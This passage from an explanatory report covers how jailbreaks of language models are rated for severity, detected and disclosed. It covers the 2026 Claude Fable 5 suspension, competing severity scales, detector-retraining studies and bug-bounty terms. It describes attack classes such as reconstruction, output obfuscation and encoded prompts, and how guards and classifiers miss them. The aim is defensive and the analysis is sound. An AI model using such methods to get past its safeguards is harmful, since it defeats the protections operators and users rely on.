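The paper's headline figure of 78% accuracy measures how well the system told low-risk from moderate-risk prompts, not the share of working jailbreaks it caught. The paper does not explain what the researchers used as the correct ratings, and labelling every prompt "low" would have matched about 55% of the tests. No prompt scored above 47, so the study could not test the high-risk band. Gasmi and colleagues infer that severe jailbreaks are rare in public forums and probably stay private, but another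 possible explanation is that the formula seldom gives high scores.

They also moved the boundaries between the bands after seeing the results. In the original bands, prompts scoring 42 to 47 succeeded less often than those scoring 34 to 41, which made the scale look wrong. The new bands put both groups together. The new boundaries may be better, but they would need to be tested on a new set of prompts to show that.

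The study is smaller than its number of tests suggests, because they are repeated trials of the same 198 prompts. The results are therefore much better evidence about those prompts than about jailbreaks in general. Even in a random sample of that size, Discord's 43% share would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way. This sample wasn't random, and it left out private channels and languages other than English. The study also tested models from only two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. PrompTrend is good evidence that a small group can build such a pipeline, but its results only weakly support the order in which its scores rank jailbreaks.

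### The suspension and return of Fable 5

In June 2026 a disagreement over the severity of one jailbreak led to a widely used model being taken offline for 19 days. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners for defensive security work. Amazon researchers then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. CNAS adds that US officials received reports that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken the model.

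Компьютерное Обозрение's *Уряд США та Anthropic розробляють єдині стандарти безпеки АІ* relays the account White House officials gave POLITICO. The officials considered the vulnerability critical and demanded that Anthropic withdraw the models at once. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused to recall Fable 5. He argued that the flaws were limited and posed no real threat, and that no developer could make a model completely immune. The Commerce Department then imposed export controls. Anthropic's published timeline does not mention the demand or the refusal.

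The order of 12 June barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that it applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Customers faced a similar difficulty, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that such controls can also apply to internal tools and autonomous agents that automatically send requests to a restricted model.

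CNAS reported that by 26 June Anthropic was describing the finding as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" for which it had only "verbal evidence", while the administration stressed that the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". The partner's credibility was a good reason to take the report seriously, but it didn't show how much harm the jailbreak could do. If Anthropic had only a verbal account at first, it could not have confirmed the finding properly.

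The talks nearly broke down, according to POLITICO's sources. They recovered through emergency calls between Anthropic executives, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Both sides agreed that the government had no clear way to assess such incidents, and Anthropic sent researchers to the Commerce Department to work on fixes and on criteria for rating severity.

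Anthropic also tried the reported tasks on other models. Several less capable models, including GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own Opus 4.8, found the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code. Anthropic called the jailbreak minor because these results suggested that it gave access only to routine defensive work.

The comparison is strong evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report were not unique to Fable 5, provided the other models had to search for the flaws without hints, but it is weaker evidence about what else the technique might have produced. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and Fable 5 was the same model with stronger safeguards. An official could accept all of Anthropic's comparisons and still worry that a more determined user would get something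 worse with the same technique. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities of that kind.

To get the controls lifted, Anthropic worked with the government on the new classifier, which stops the reported technique over 99% of the time but raises more false alarms. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, so after a false alarm the user usually gets a weaker answer rather than none. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CAISI's reported praise for the old safeguards seems at odds with the order that another part of the department had issued.

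Some access to Mythos 5 returned first, after the government approved a set of US organisations on 26 June. The Commerce Secretary announced on 30 June that the controls on both models had been lifted (RANE, 2026), and Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July. Bove (2026) called the result a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

### Two schemes for rating severity

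CNAS published its proposal while Fable 5 was still offline. It suggests that the US government judge each jailbreak on four axes:

- Universality is the range of requests the jailbreak works on: a single prompt, many prompts in one domain, or many across several domains.
- Depth is the kind of use it survives. Some jailbreaks work only for a single exchange, others through a longer conversation, and the deepest through long tasks that a model carries out as an agent.
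- Unlocks are the dangerous things it releases, from mild or already available material to capabilities that could cause severe harm and that people could not otherwise get.
- Diffusion is the number of people who can obtain or reproduce it. At the low end a single sophisticated team has it. Further up, moderately capable groups share the method, then someone publishes the technique, and finally someone publishes the prompt itself.

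CNAS expects officials to weigh the axes and choose a response, from a patch to cutting off public access. It doesn't assign points to the axes or give a rule for combining them. It also proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variants of it and test it on models from across the industry. Anthropic didn't publish this kind of comparison between models until 30 June, after the government had acted.

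The second scheme, Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS), covers only cybersecurity and does use points. Anthropic drew it up with partners that include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and published it in July 2026. It too has four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including other public models. The top score of 4 is for expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. A jailbreak whose output needs an expert to pick out the useful parts scores lower.
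- Breadth is how many distinct offensive tasks the technique works on. If it works on only a single vulnerability, it scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to get from knowing the technique to running an attack. The skill in question is skill with language models, since capability gain already deals with security expertise.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets 0.

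The scores add up to a level from 0 (informational) through low, medium and high to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If capability gain is 0, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise, for example when no fix is likely soon or when the jailbreak becomes worse in combination with another.

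When the scores are added, a high score on one axis can make up for a low score on another, so a grave jailbreak that only one researcher knows about may get the same total as a modest one that everybody knows. The power to raise a level helps with this problem, but it brings back the kind of judgement call that divided Anthropic and the government in June.

Anthropic still called its scale an early draft in late November 2026. By then the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had released version 1.0 of a very similar Jailbreak Rating Framework. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the framework scores each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on four axes, and the capability gain score limits how high or low the final rating can be. A jailbreak gets 3 for capability gain if the model performs about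 as well as it would without safeguards, and 3 for scope if it works unchanged on at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

| What the axis covers | CNAS | CJS draft | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | Unlocks | Capability gain | Capability gain |
| How many tasks it works on | Universality | Breadth | Capability scope |
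| How long an interaction it survives | Depth | None | None |
| How little effort an attack takes | None | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment |
| How easily people can get it | Diffusion | Discoverability | Ease of discovery |

The lack of a depth axis matters most for agents. A jailbreak that holds for only one exchange may be enough to extract dangerous text, but it is unlikely to keep an agent complying throughout a long attack. The industry scales can reflect this difference only indirectly, for example through a lower score for ease.

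### The same technique, secret and then public

Suppose a trusted outside tester finds a jailbreak that gets expert-level exploit code from a model. It works on several types of vulnerability but requires skilled prompting. It would score 4 for capability gain on the CJS scale, fairly high for breadth and low for ease. Its discoverability score would be 0 while the tester keeps it confidential.

Then somebody posts the technique on a public forum. Discoverability goes from 0 to the full score, which raises the total, although the model and the first three scores have not changed. If the post includes a ready-made prompt that works on the first attempt, ease of weaponization should also rise, because users no longer need the tester's skill. On the CNAS scheme, diffusion moves from one end of its range to the other, while universality, depth and unlocks stay the same.

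A jailbreak is harder to score if it is secret but easy to find. The CJS draft gives 0 to a jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, and the full score to one so easy to find that it might as well be public. A jailbreak can fit both descriptions, because a second team can find it even if the reporter keeps it confidential.

FAR.AI's tests give a rough estimate of what it costs to find a jailbreak. Its automated search cost about $58 for each universal jailbreak it found on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found none on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol after spending more than $14,200. Keeping a jailbreak secret does little to protect a model when anyone can find another for $58. However, the search used only public techniques, so a high cost doesn't show that an original attack would be expensive to find.

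It makes sense for a team to rate each confirmed jailbreak twice at intake, once as things stand and once as if it had just appeared on a public forum. If the second rating would justify an emergency response, the team can prepare one while the technique is still private.

### How the baseline moves

A rating can also fall without any change to the model or the jailbreak. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had got a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak serious. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so a jailbreak that gets a present-day model to find it provides a capability gain of 0 and is rated CJS-0.

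Under the same rule, the Fable 5 jailbreak would probably be rated CJS-0. If weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, the technique gave attackers nothing new, and the scoring would stop at the first axis. The company with the most to gain from that rating published the scale after the dispute. The principle is still reasonable, since blocking one model achieves little if an attacker can get the same help from another.

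But under this principle, if several developers release models that leak the same dangerous capability, each can rate its own leak at 0 because the other models already provide it. The scale measures what one jailbreak adds to the tools already available, so it doesn't measure how much more dangerous those tools have become as a whole. According to Tom's Hardware, the Frontier Model Forum stresses that a jailbreak rated 0 isn't necessarily harmless, and that developers should handle it through their ordinary policies and existing security ratings.

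Ratings also go out of date quickly because the baseline moves. Anyone who records only "CJS-2" will not know a year later whether the rating still applies, so the record should include the date and the tools and models that the assessor used for comparison.

### From a rating to an assignment

How urgent a jailbreak is depends on the system a team is defending as well as on the jailbreak's general severity level. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* makes this point by comparing a customer-service chatbot with a model that can act on a company's production systems without supervision. The same jailbreak would have very different consequences in each. To rank its own work, a team therefore needs to consider the severity level together with what the model can read, what it can change and whether a person has to approve its actions.

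The newsletter draws on the history of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. For years US federal agencies set their repair deadlines largely by that score. The score did not reflect whether anyone was exploiting the flaw or whether attackers could reach the affected machine, and the government has since replaced it with a decision method that accounts for such factors. The author expects jailbreak scores to have similar problems, because most organisations never did the work of adapting CVSS scores to their own systems. He helped found a rival scoring project at OWASP, a software security non-profit, but the history of CVSS supports his prediction.

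Evidence of use should therefore raise a jailbreak's priority. One that appears in the team's own logs deserves attention before a higher-rated one that nobody has tried against the system. Anthropic takes a similar view of the worst cases. Its example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to cripple power grids or banks, and it promises to start preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

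Who gets the assignment depends on what the team controls. A developer can send the jailbreak to the people who maintain its classifier. A company that rents its model usually can't change the safeguards inside it, but it can report the jailbreak to the developer and meanwhile remove some of the model's permissions or require a person to approve its actions. After the June suspension, such a company should also have someone who knows which business processes depend on a single model and what will replace it if it becomes unavailable overnight, as Fable 5 did.

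Each assignment also needs a review date, because by then a technique may have become public, a fix may have failed or a weaker model may have become more capable. Gasmi and colleagues designed PrompTrend to retest every prompt after 7, 30, 90 and 180 days, but had not yet run those retests when they published. A small team could follow that schedule for its most serious cases and retest sooner whenever the model or its safeguards change.

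## Updating detectors between model releases

When classifier maintainers learn of a confirmed jailbreak, they have to block it and its likely variants long before anyone retrains the main model. They also have to avoid blocking the harmless requests that make up nearly all traffic.

A detector's false negative rate is the share of real jailbreaks it misses, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless requests it wrongly flags. Most detectors give each prompt a score, and the owner sets the threshold above which the system blocks the prompt. Lowering the threshold catches more jailbreaks but also flags more harmless requests, so a false negative rate means little without the false positive rate reported alongside it.

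### How a detector goes out of date

A detector learns from examples collected up to some date. People then write new jailbreaks and ask new kinds of harmless questions, so the training data represents the traffic less and less well. Researchers call this distribution shift. Piet and colleagues measured it on 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. They fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to detect jailbreaks using the first month of data, and did not update it afterwards. With the false positive rate held at 0.1%, the model missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

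The drift in this dataset is partly simulated, because only the companies that run chatbots can see who used which jailbreak on which day. For about 3,000 of the jailbreaks, the researchers worked from 188 archived snapshots of JailbreakChat, the website where users voted on prompts. They found 76 usable exploits there and drew ten jailbreaks for each day. Each draw had an even chance of imitating a novice, who picks something well known, or an experienced user, who follows whatever is gaining votes:

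probability of choosing jailbreak *i* = φᵢ / (φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₘ)

φ is the prompt's net vote count that day for a novice, and the rate at which that count is rising for an experienced user. Negative values are treated as zero. The researchers then paired each exploit they drew with a different harmful request, so that a detector could not succeed by memorising the requests.

The other 900 or so jailbreaks are real posts from Shen and colleagues' collection. Piet and colleagues relabelled the posts by hand and discarded most of them, often because the prompt was a long story written to get one kind of explicit content.

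The simulation probably makes updating look easier than it is. The same 76 exploits return for weeks with new payloads, so a detector that has encountered an exploit once has a good chance of recognising it again. In real life, people who copy jailbreaks also edit them.

### Retraining every week

People could label each week's prompts and retrain the detector on them, but a busy service receives far too many. Piet and colleagues let the detector do the labelling:

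1. People label the first month of prompts, and the team trains the detector on them.
2. The detector classifies the next week's prompts as they arrive.
3. The team adds those prompts to the training set and treats the detector's verdicts as correct.
4. The team retrains the detector on everything collected so far, uses it for the following week, and goes back to step 2.

Training a detector on its own classifications relies on jailbreaks changing gradually. A prompt that differs slightly from known jailbreaks still scores high enough to be classified as one. Once that prompt is in the training set, the next variant again differs only slightly from an example the detector was trained on.

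Over the whole period, at a 0.1% false positive rate, the detector that was never retrained missed about 4% of jailbreaks. The self-trained detector missed 0.3%, the same share as a detector retrained weekly on human labels for every prompt. In the last month of data, monthly retraining worked as well as weekly retraining.

The method did worse when the researchers economised. The miss rates below are for a more lenient false positive rate of 1%:

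| Set-up | Never retrained | Own labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of human labels to start | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| One week of human labels to start | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| One week to start, retrained monthly | 2.0% | 3.3% | 0.2% |
| One month to start, model a third of the size | 6.5% | 5.4% | 0.3% |
| One month to start, only a final layer trained | 3.6% | 4.4% | 0.1% |

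A jailbreak that the detector misses enters the training set labelled as harmless, and next week's detector learns to let it through. A weak first detector misses more jailbreaks, so later detectors train on more wrong labels. Human labels prevent this feedback, which is why the last column hardly changes.

In two of the economy versions, self-training looks slightly better or worse than leaving the detector fixed, depending on the threshold. With one week of initial labels and a false positive rate of 0.3%, for example, weekly self-training missed 2.7% and the fixed detector missed 4.5%. The researchers ran most of these variations only once, and the fixed detector's results varied by about two percentage points between runs of the main experiment, so most of the gaps between the first two columns are too small to trust. The gap between self-labels and human labels in the last four rows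 is harder to attribute to chance.

Piet and colleagues also tried to save computing time by retraining only on the half of the data about which the detector was least certain. The miss rate rose from 0.2% to 2.2%. They conclude that a self-trained detector also needs the easy examples, to keep its own labelling errors from corrupting it. A team that can spare a few hours a week could label the uncertain prompts by hand and let the detector label the rest. This would put the human effort where the detector's labels are least reliable, though the study didn't test it.

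All these results come from single messages written by hand, using exploits that work for many requests. The researchers excluded multi-turn attacks and assumed that attackers either didn't know about the detector or didn't try to evade it. An attacker who watches what the detector blocks and adapts could produce the kind of sudden change that self-training handles badly.

### A million requests a day

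Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are jailbreaks. A detector that misses 4% of jailbreaks lets 40 through each day. If weekly retraining lowers the miss rate to 0.3%, 3 get through. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector raises 999 false alarms a day on the 999,000 harmless requests in both cases.

Even the better detector's alarms are false about half the time, since it flags 997 jailbreaks and 999 harmless requests. If only 100 of the million requests were jailbreaks, about ten alarms in eleven would be false with the same error rates, and an operator that suspended an account on every alarm would punish mostly innocent people. At a false positive rate of 1%, which many papers use, the service would have nearly 10,000 false alarms a day.

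### Testing what a prompt does

Self-training has no good answer to a jailbreak that looks like nothing before it. For these, Piet and colleagues built a second system, active monitoring, which ignores the wording of a prompt and tests whether it works as a jailbreak:

1. A moderation program reads the main model's reply. The system examines a prompt further only if the reply was harmful.
2. A language model separates the suspected exploit from its payload and leaves a blank where the payload was. It got this right 95% of the time.
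3. The system fills the blank with ten known harmful requests in turn, each for a different kind of harm, and sends the results to a small test model.
4. The moderation program names the kind of harm in each reply. If the replies cover at least five kinds, the system classifies the prompt as a jailbreak.

The fourth step counts kinds of harm because some long prompts make the test model ignore whatever request is put in the blank. The model then answers the original question ten times, which gives ten harmful replies but only one kind of harm. A real universal jailbreak gets the model to answer the new requests as well.

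At a 1% false positive rate, active monitoring caught 81.5% of all jailbreak attempts and 95.9% of those that had produced a harmful reply, so it did worse than the retrained detector on familiar attacks. It did better on two automated attacks that were absent from the training data, catching 40% of the prompts from one and 59% from the other, compared with 9% and 12% for the retrained detector.

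Active monitoring begins only after the main model has answered, so the first person to use a new jailbreak gets what they wanted. Narrow jailbreaks fail the test by design. The study also had false alarms, because its test model, Mistral-7B, sometimes answered harmful requests that contained no jailbreak, and because the moderation program reacted to harmless text containing words like "wound".

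These alarms make it risky to feed the results straight back into the detector. When the researchers let active monitoring overrule the detector automatically, the share of jailbreaks caught rose from 99.8% to 99.9% and the false positive rate from 1.0% to 1.1%. In the service imagined above, that would mean catching one more jailbreak and flagging 999 more harmless requests each day. Piet and colleagues suggest using active monitoring mainly to bring possible new attacks to human analysts, who can add the confirmed ones to the training set.

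### Learning from one example

An analyst who confirms a new jailbreak may have only one example of it. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) studied how much protection a team can build from so little. They pointed out that people had publicly broken even strong defences within hours of release, and proposed that developers focus less on perfecting a defence and more on quickly blocking each new class of jailbreak after it appears. Their experiments support Barton-Cooper and Gleave's claim that a few examples can be enough.

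The researchers call their main technique jailbreak proliferation. A language model reads the captured jailbreak, summarises its strategy and writes imitations that pursue other harmful goals, about 1,000 for each strategy. The team then trains its detector on the imitations and harmless requests.

They tested this on six attack strategies and three models (GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B), each with a guard model in front that checked incoming prompts. Each strategy had a standard form and an altered form that the defence had never seen. After the defence had seen one example of each strategy, fine-tuning the guard cut the success rate of the standard forms by a factor of more than 240 and that of the altered forms by a factor of more than 15. The figure for altered forms is the better guide to practice, because attackers change a jailbreak once it stops working.

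Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text patterns to match the known jailbreak and its imitations. The patterns cut the success rate of the standard forms more than fifteenfold, but they lost much more of their effect on the altered forms than the fine-tuned guard did. They had overfitted, fitting the published wording better than the trick behind it. In Shen and colleagues' experiment with ChatGPT, changing a tenth of a prompt's words nearly doubled its success rate, which suggests that an attacker needs little effort to exploit this weakness. A pattern is still useful as a stopgap for the first few hours because a team can write and install one quickly.

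Using more imitations cut the average attack success rate against the fine-tuned guard from 12% with none to about 1.3% with 1,000 per strategy. Which model wrote them mattered less. Switching from the weakest model to the strongest reduced attack success by about 40%, and the improvement was uneven. The imitations may be working jailbreaks themselves, so a team should store them as carefully as the original.

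Fine-tuning the guard only slightly increased refusals of harmless requests. This may be partly because the harmless requests used in training and testing both came from WildChat. A team whose users send different kinds of harmless requests from those in its training data could see more false alarms.

Rapid response also requires someone to notice the jailbreak in time and a team to test and install an update quickly. Peng and colleagues add that it suits cases where harm builds up over many exchanges, or where attackers first try a jailbreak on something minor. If one reply can do great damage, blocking the second attempt is too late. They also warn that attackers who know how a response system works may design attacks to evade it.

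### Unfamiliar prompts and forgotten attacks

A team can also try to detect new attacks by how unusual they look. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) first tested an existing guard, Llama Guard 8B, on 100 plainly worded unsafe prompts, of which it caught 72%. When they rewrote the same prompts with one technique from each of three attack classes, the guard caught 50% of those in a template, 20% disguised as code and 12% in an encoding. The 12% comes from one encoding and 100 prompts, so it illustrates how badly a guard can fail on attacks it hasn't seen, but it isn't an estimate of how guards usually perform.

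AdaptiveGuard is a guard built on GPT-2, a very small language model by current standards, with 137 million parameters. It classifies prompts as safe or unsafe and also measures how far each one lies from the prompts it trained on. It represents a prompt *x* as a list of numbers *f*(*x*) and calculates the Mahalanobis distance to the average *μ* of the safe training prompts, and then to that of the unsafe ones:

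d(x) = √( (f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ) )

The matrix Σ records how the training prompts vary, so a difference counts for more where those prompts vary little. The guard takes the smaller of the two distances and flags the prompt as unfamiliar if that distance is greater than it is for 99% of the training prompts. In a test with 1,050 jailbreaks of ten types, it flagged 95.5% of them, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks.

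The researchers then updated the guard on flagged jailbreaks, one prompt at a time, and after each update tested it on 50 others of the same type. It reached its best performance after a median of 2 updates (range 2 to 38). Jailbreaks that used an encoding or a less common language were among those that needed the most updates. Llama Guard, updated in the same way, needed a median of 4. Both guards recovered quickly from most attacks, so whether a guard was updated mattered more than which of the two was used.

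The conditions were favourable, because the guard learned only from jailbreaks it had already flagged correctly. In use, it would never learn from the ones it missed. Its training prompts were also all shorter than 100 characters, so many jailbreak templates would look unfamiliar because of their length alone. The comparison set contained ordinary natural-language prompts but no category of harmless, unusual inputs such as pasted code or encoded text. A live system would flag many of those too, and would start to block them if it learned them as attacks. A person should therefore check each flagged prompt before the guard trains on it.

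Training on new attacks can also make a guard worse at what it could already do. Yang and colleagues compared full fine-tuning, which can change every parameter, with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small addition. Both methods produced guards that blocked almost all of the new attacks. The guards were also tested on ordinary prompts using the F1 score, which combines missed prompts and false alarms in one number. The fully fine-tuned guard scored 80% and the LoRA guard scored 85%.

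A guard may also forget older attacks as it learns new ones, and the evidence on this is weaker. The researchers trained one guard on all ten attack types in sequence and report that it blocked every test prompt of every type. They conclude that it retains its knowledge of earlier attacks. But the procedure they describe tests the guard on each type just after training on that type, so it does not show whether the guard could still block the first type after learning the tenth.

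A team can check this by keeping test prompts from every attack family it has blocked and running them all on each update before release. It can also train on all past data each time, as Piet and colleagues did. They note that the training set then grows without limit, which may become expensive over several years.

### When more training data is not enough

Some weaknesses come from the information a detector receives. Anthropic's first-generation system used separate classifiers for the user's input and the model's output. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype that withstood thousands of hours of human testing. Anthropic reports that participants in a public challenge to the first-generation system found one universal jailbreak.

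*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that further testing exposed two classes of attack on this design. Reconstruction attacks scatter pieces of a harmful request through harmless material for the model to reassemble. Output obfuscation attacks get the model to disguise its answer. No matter how many examples it has trained on, a classifier that reads only the answer can't reliably judge text whose meaning depends on the question.

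These attacks make the model's answers worse. One cut Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%. A detector can therefore reduce the quality of the help attackers get even when they evade it. The difference between the two attacks suggests that others may do less damage, and Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find them.

The researchers replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the request. This used 50% more compute, so they added a first classifier that needs less compute and passes on only suspicious exchanges. In the final version, they replaced this first classifier with a probe. They tested each design by paying people to attack it with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if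 it got answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Share of live traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
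| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The saving in compute is large and easy to verify. The gain in security is less certain, because testers made only one finding against the final design in 198,000 attempts. At the third design's discovery rate, that many attempts would produce about 1.7 findings, so one is unremarkable. Even at the oldest design's rate, there would be about a 12% chance of one finding or none, assuming the attempts are independent. Such tests can also miss attacks. No participant in the third design's reward programme found an attack that got detailed answers to all eight questions, but experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and substantial effort.

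Cunningham and colleagues compare the final design's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% published for the first generation, but their own table gives 0.073% for the older design, which makes the gap much smaller. At a million requests a day, a rate of 0.05% would mean 500 refusals. That count isn't comparable with the 999 false alarms calculated earlier, because it includes justified refusals and the classifier looks only for help with this one group of weapons.

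The 0.05% figure comes from a shadow deployment in December 2025, in which a new classifier classifies real traffic but blocks nothing. Any team can test an update this way to see what it would have blocked before turning it on.

The probe has to change with each new model, because the activations it reads mean something different in another model. A separate classifier that reads only text can stay in use when the main model changes, although its owner should still test it against the new model.

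### Rules instead of retraining

A defence can also learn without retraining. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Hu and Hooi, August 2026) describes a system that keeps a written list of rules outside the model. For each prompt, a language model first identifies the wrapper, meaning the structure around the request, such as nested role-play. The system looks up at most two rules for that wrapper and decides whether to answer, refuse gently or refuse firmly. A judge then scores the reply for harm from 1 to 10. If the score is 7 or more, the system counts the attack as successful and writes a new rule that describes the wrapper but not the topic, so the rule can cover other requests in the same attack family.

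The list starts empty, so no rule covers the first attacks of a new kind. Hu and Hooi sent four attack families through the system in batches of 20 prompts, and on Gemini 3 Flash Preview the attack success rate fell to nearly zero after the first batch. On the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, a code-based attack succeeded 57.0% of the time without the defence and 1.4% with it, counting the early successes. Each family arrived in its own stream, so every attack after the first batch resembled earlier ones, whereas live traffic is more mixed. Some of the reported success rates are 0.1%, but a single success in the 520 test prompts would give about 0.2%, so the smallest figures deserve little weight.

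The rules also led to more refusals of legitimate requests, although Hu and Hooi claim in the abstract that over-refusal does not increase as the list grows. In their own test on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, refusals rose from 3.6% with an empty list to 9.6% after the system had learned from all four families. They blame the step that names the wrapper rather than the list itself, because that step mistook phrases such as "kill a process" for attacks. But the same mistake did no harm when the list was empty, so the distinction hardly matters to the user. XSTest is designed to provoke such mistakes, though, and accuracy on ordinary knowledge and mathematics tests stayed within about two points.

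False alarms fall mostly on people whose normal work resembles an attack, as they did on programmers with Fable 5's updated classifier. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than a separate classifier did. The overall false positive rate can hide this problem: if all 999 false alarms in the million-request service fell on 10,000 requests from security staff, about a tenth of their requests would fail, but the overall rate would still be 0.1%. Before each update, a team should test the new detector on real requests from the groups it is most likely to flag wrongly and report each group's false positive rate.

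### What an organisation that rents a model can change

An organisation that rents a language model usually can't change the safeguards inside it, but it can put its own guard between the model and its users. Yang and colleagues worked with Transurban, a toll-road company whose customer-service assistant runs on a language model, and designed AdaptiveGuard for such systems. They trained it in an hour and a half on one graphics card. It checks a prompt in about a hundredth of a second, and an update takes 0.6 seconds per example. People need more time than this to confirm new jailbreaks and test the updates.

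A rule list also works with a rented model, because it acts only through prompts. In Hu and Hooi's tests, it tripled the number of model calls and made replies take 43% longer. The extra calls and delay may be acceptable for an assistant that handles a few sensitive requests, but less so for a chatbot with heavy traffic.

Jailbreaks are easier to guard against when an assistant has a narrow purpose. An assistant that answers questions about tolls can pass any unfamiliar request to a person or a fixed menu, whether or not it is an attack. A general coding assistant has to accept unfamiliar requests, so it needs a more accurate detector.

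The renter can also choose a threshold to suit its request volume. With 10,000 requests a day and a 0.1% false positive rate, it would get about ten false alarms a day, few enough for one person to read. The provider can't tune its safeguards so closely to each customer.

The renter should build training examples and test suspected exploits on a model it runs itself, to avoid risking its account with the provider. Peng and colleagues generated their imitations with an open-weight Llama model, and Piet and colleagues replayed exploits on Mistral.

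The provider may update its model or classifier at any time, and either change can open a gap that the renter's guard didn't previously need to cover. The renter should rerun its tests after each change and keep the previous version of its guard, so it can switch back if an update to the guard starts blocking customers. The guard protects only the renter's own users, so the provider's other customers remain exposed to a new jailbreak until somebody reports it and the provider fixes it.

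## Reporting, sharing and withholding a new jailbreak

Suppose a red teamer has found a universal jailbreak that works on models from two developers. She has six main choices, and they differ in who gets time to prepare:

| Choice | Who gains time | Who loses time |
|---|---|---|
| Tell one developer | That developer, which can work on a fix before attackers know | The other developer, whose users stay exposed |
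| Tell both developers | Both, since they can start at once | The finder, who has to file each report separately |
| Tell a government body | Officials, who can test other models and warn operators | The developer, if officials act before it has confirmed the finding |
| Publish an outline | Other defenders, who can test for the attack family | Developers without a fix, because skilled attackers can start reconstructing the method |
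| Publish everything | Attackers, and defenders whom nobody would have told privately | Developers, who no longer have a head start |
| Stay silent | Anyone already using the jailbreak | Every defender |

She can combine these choices, for example by reporting privately now and publishing an outline after the fix. Whether she may do so depends largely on the terms of the channel she reports through.

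### What the developers accept

Anthropic and OpenAI both run standing programmes that pay for jailbreaks, but only for those that yield dangerous biological information. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions. Participants apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and get free access to the latest model and its classifiers for testing. They may say that they take part, but they need Anthropic's consent to disclose any jailbreak, even one it has already fixed. Anthropic may share or publish their submissions indefinitely.

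In July OpenAI (2026) turned its biology bounty into an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Participants also sign an NDA. In the previous round, the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, the NDA covered all prompts, findings and communications, and the full reward went only to the first person whose jailbreak got answers to all five test questions. That rule encourages quick reporting but gives a second finder little reason to report.

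People who find other jailbreaks have fewer options. OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March that accepted some prompt injections, if they worked at least half the time, but excluded jailbreaks. It referred people who find jailbreaks to private campaigns on particular kinds of harm.

Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, which opened in the summer, has much looser terms. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can submit a jailbreak without an NDA, publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected developers. The programme pays nothing. Anthropic also promised that a team would watch its main jailbreak channels around the clock.

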